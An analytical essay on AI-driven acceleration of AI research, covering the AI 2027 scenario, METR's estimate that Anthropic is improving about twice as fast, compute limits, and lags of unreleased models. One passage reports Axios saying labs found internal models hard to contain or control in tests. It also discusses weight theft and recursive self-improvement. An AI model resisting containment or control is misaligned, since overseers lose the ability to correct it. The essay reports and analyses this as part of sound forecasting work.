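This loop also speeds up followers as their models improve, so it doesn't necessarily put them further behind in time. But when progress is faster, the same delay leaves a larger gap in capability. If the leader makes 6 months' worth of progress at the old pace in one half-year, 12 in the next and 24 in the one after, a follower that stays half a year behind trails by 6 months of old-pace progress, then 12, then 24. The delay itself grows only if the follower moves more slowly than the leader did at the same stage, for instance because it has fewer chips or can no longer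 copy from the leader.

Keeping the best model private stops some of this copying. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, or learn from it which new abilities are possible, as they could with o1. They can still pay for the leader's older public models and use them in their own research, so the leader's advantage is how much better its private model is than its public ones.

Information can still leak in most other ways. Employees change jobs and talk to friends, hackers can steal code, and other labs can have the same ideas. Suppliers and testers may also have access to an unreleased model, which is how outsiders got to use Claude Mythos Preview. Stolen weights also become more valuable, because a thief with enough chips can use the model to speed up its own research.

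### The forecast in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop in a detailed scenario. The leader is a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are 3 to 9 months behind in late 2025. OpenBrain then finishes training Agent-1, a model especially good at AI research. By early 2026, Agent-1 lets the company improve its methods 50% faster than it could without AI, and faster than its competitors can.

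Methods account for about half of all progress in the scenario, so this raises OpenBrain's overall pace by about 25%. OpenBrain would gain three months a year on a rival that gets no help from AI. In January 2027 OpenBrain has a better model, Agent-2, which triples its progress on methods. It keeps Agent-2 for internal use, and China steals the weights a month later.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) explains the assumptions behind the theft. Dean thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 for weights at the end of 2024 and expected leading American companies to reach level 3 in 2026. For methods, Dean ranked the ten most useful kilobytes of a lab's research from the past month and asked whether an attacker could get more than one. A $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees of the leading company had broad access to its methods, rising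 to about 2,000 in 2026, and that 0.5% to 1% of them, or between 5 and 20 people, were leaking to China.

In the scenario, China regularly gets American methods but stays about six months behind until it steals Agent-2. It has only about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its weaker models help less with research. This differs from Aschenbrenner's view that leaked methods would cancel an American lead. If the lead also depends on chips and on a private model that keeps finding new methods, a thief who takes only the methods has to keep stealing new ones.

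Dean also expected automation to make secrets easier to keep, because a lab whose models do most of the research can tell fewer people about it. In the forecast, the number of employees with access to recent methods falls to 200 in 2027 and then to about 100. At OpenAI's average departure rate, about 36 of those 200 would leave within a year, compared with about 360 if 2,000 had access.

No lab had clearly pulled away by the end of 2025. On public scores, OpenAI led Google by only about two months of progress and Anthropic by about four, and Anthropic passed it in June 2026. The close scores are weak evidence against the forecast, because they leave out the unreleased models that are supposed to drive the loop. They could mean that AI wasn't yet helping much with research, or that it was helping all the leading labs about equally.

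### The jump in April 2026

Mythos Preview was the first large jump attributed to something inside a lab. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about the model, quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but did not describe what they had discovered.

That sounds much like the secret breakthrough Aschenbrenner predicted, but whatever Anthropic had found did not leave OpenAI far behind in cyber capability. AISI also measured an unusually large jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month.

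Anthropic had also suggested that Mythos made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI helped as much as if every technical employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It calls a gain that large very unlikely.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence of a loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

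According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The benchmark data covered unreleased models, but Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

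The main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how it is calculated. Other choices gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the ratio to 1.4. METR said this drop may have occurred because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's models also score so high on many of the tests that little room remains to measure improvement. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

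Unreleased models make the acceleration much easier to see. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Including the internal models rules out that explanation and raises an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life".

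Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes it has useful knowledge that its rivals lack, the kind Aschenbrenner predicted labs would develop. But a company can easily overestimate the value of its secrets, and it loses little by redacting too much.

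Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. It said in an August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that a factor above two was plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

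In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a lab meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had seen from current ones. A company about to sell shares has a reason to present its progress as rapid, but Anthropic's statements were more cautious than METR's estimate.

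### How much AI has to help, and what compute allows

If AI doubles a lab's overall progress, it must speed up work on methods by more than that, because training compute keeps growing at its usual rate. If methods normally account for a share s of progress, they have to improve

1 + 1/s

times as fast for overall progress to double. The factor is 3 if methods account for half of progress and 2.5 if they account for two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

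Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, progress on methods is proportional to

√(researchers' work × compute for experiments)

If experiments get no extra compute, researchers must get nine times as much done to triple the work on methods. New ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra guesses that the current gain is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold. Both figures are much higher than the fourfold gain that Redwood Research doubted in April.

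Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the amount of code instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Assuming each line was as useful as before, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone at least doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

METR's 80% may overstate AI's share of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a critique, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. A lab whose researchers have more ideas will want to buy more chips to test them. By the critique's calculation, AI would then account for 44% of the acceleration and extra research compute for 36%. This assumes Anthropic could get the extra chips without paying much more for each one.

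Chips therefore limit the loop, but having more of them could also help one lab get ahead. OpenAI had about 2.8 times as much compute as xAI at the end of 2025. If both had equally good internal models and researchers and devoted the same share of their chips to experiments, OpenAI would find methods about 1.7 times as fast, according to Cotra's formula. If models did most of the research, chips would also limit how many copies each lab could run, and OpenAI's speed advantage would be closer to 2.8 times.

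Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies two main limits on such a loop: scarce compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. It says labs could plausibly get around both, since better methods also reduce the compute that experiments and training need. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than any person, but this makes its progress on methods only four times as fast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

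### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

Public comparisons miss the time that a leader uses a model before releasing it. A follower's full lag is

public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Kimi K3, for example, was released 4.4 months after the leader's matching model. If the leader had used its model for three months before release and Moonshot had used Kimi K3 for one, the full lag would be 6.4 months.

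There is no good recent average for these delays. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and the gaps for o1 and Gopher were probably ten months to a year. Labs now release models much more often, which suggests shorter delays, but they may also hold back their strongest models. A safety delay like the six weeks Anthropic announced in November adds to the lag only if the lab's researchers have a working model to use in the meantime.

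On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. According to Axios, the companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

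Axios did not give a capability score or the age of any model, so we can't tell from its report how many months ahead the companies are. But if they start holding models back for longer, public comparisons will become misleading. Open-weight developers could match every model on sale and appear to have caught up while the leaders' private models moved further ahead.

### Would faster labs move apart?

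The labs may be speeding up together. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* notes that every frontier lab has publicly made automated research a goal. OpenAI's plan was the most explicit. It aimed to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" and, a little over a year later, a fully automated workforce.

OpenAI has also published some evidence of acceleration, including a chart in which its researchers' spending on Codex, its programming agent, doubles every month. Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert in September that this probably means the researchers are getting a lot of value from Codex. But some of the increase may come from researchers moving work there from ChatGPT. Denain did not consider the companies' published figures strong evidence that AI progress would soon sustain itself, and doubted that insiders had seen anything specific that should cause much more alarm.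 METR's account of the redacted evidence six weeks later makes the judgement about insiders less certain.

A broader cause can also speed up the whole field. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found signs of acceleration in three of four capability measures and linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which had by then spread to every major lab.

Anthropic's public models caught up with OpenAI's because they began improving faster. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, then by about 20 points a year until mid-August 2026. The best Chinese score also sped up, from about 14 to about 18 points a year, so China's public models roughly kept pace with Anthropic's.

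Whether a lead is growing also depends on how much the other labs have accelerated, and no known public estimate like METR's covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or the Chinese labs. If Anthropic and Google both worked at twice the old pace from now on, Google's lag, measured in time, would not grow. If Google managed only 1.4 times the old pace, Anthropic would gain about seven months of old-pace progress on it each year, which Google would need about five months to make up.
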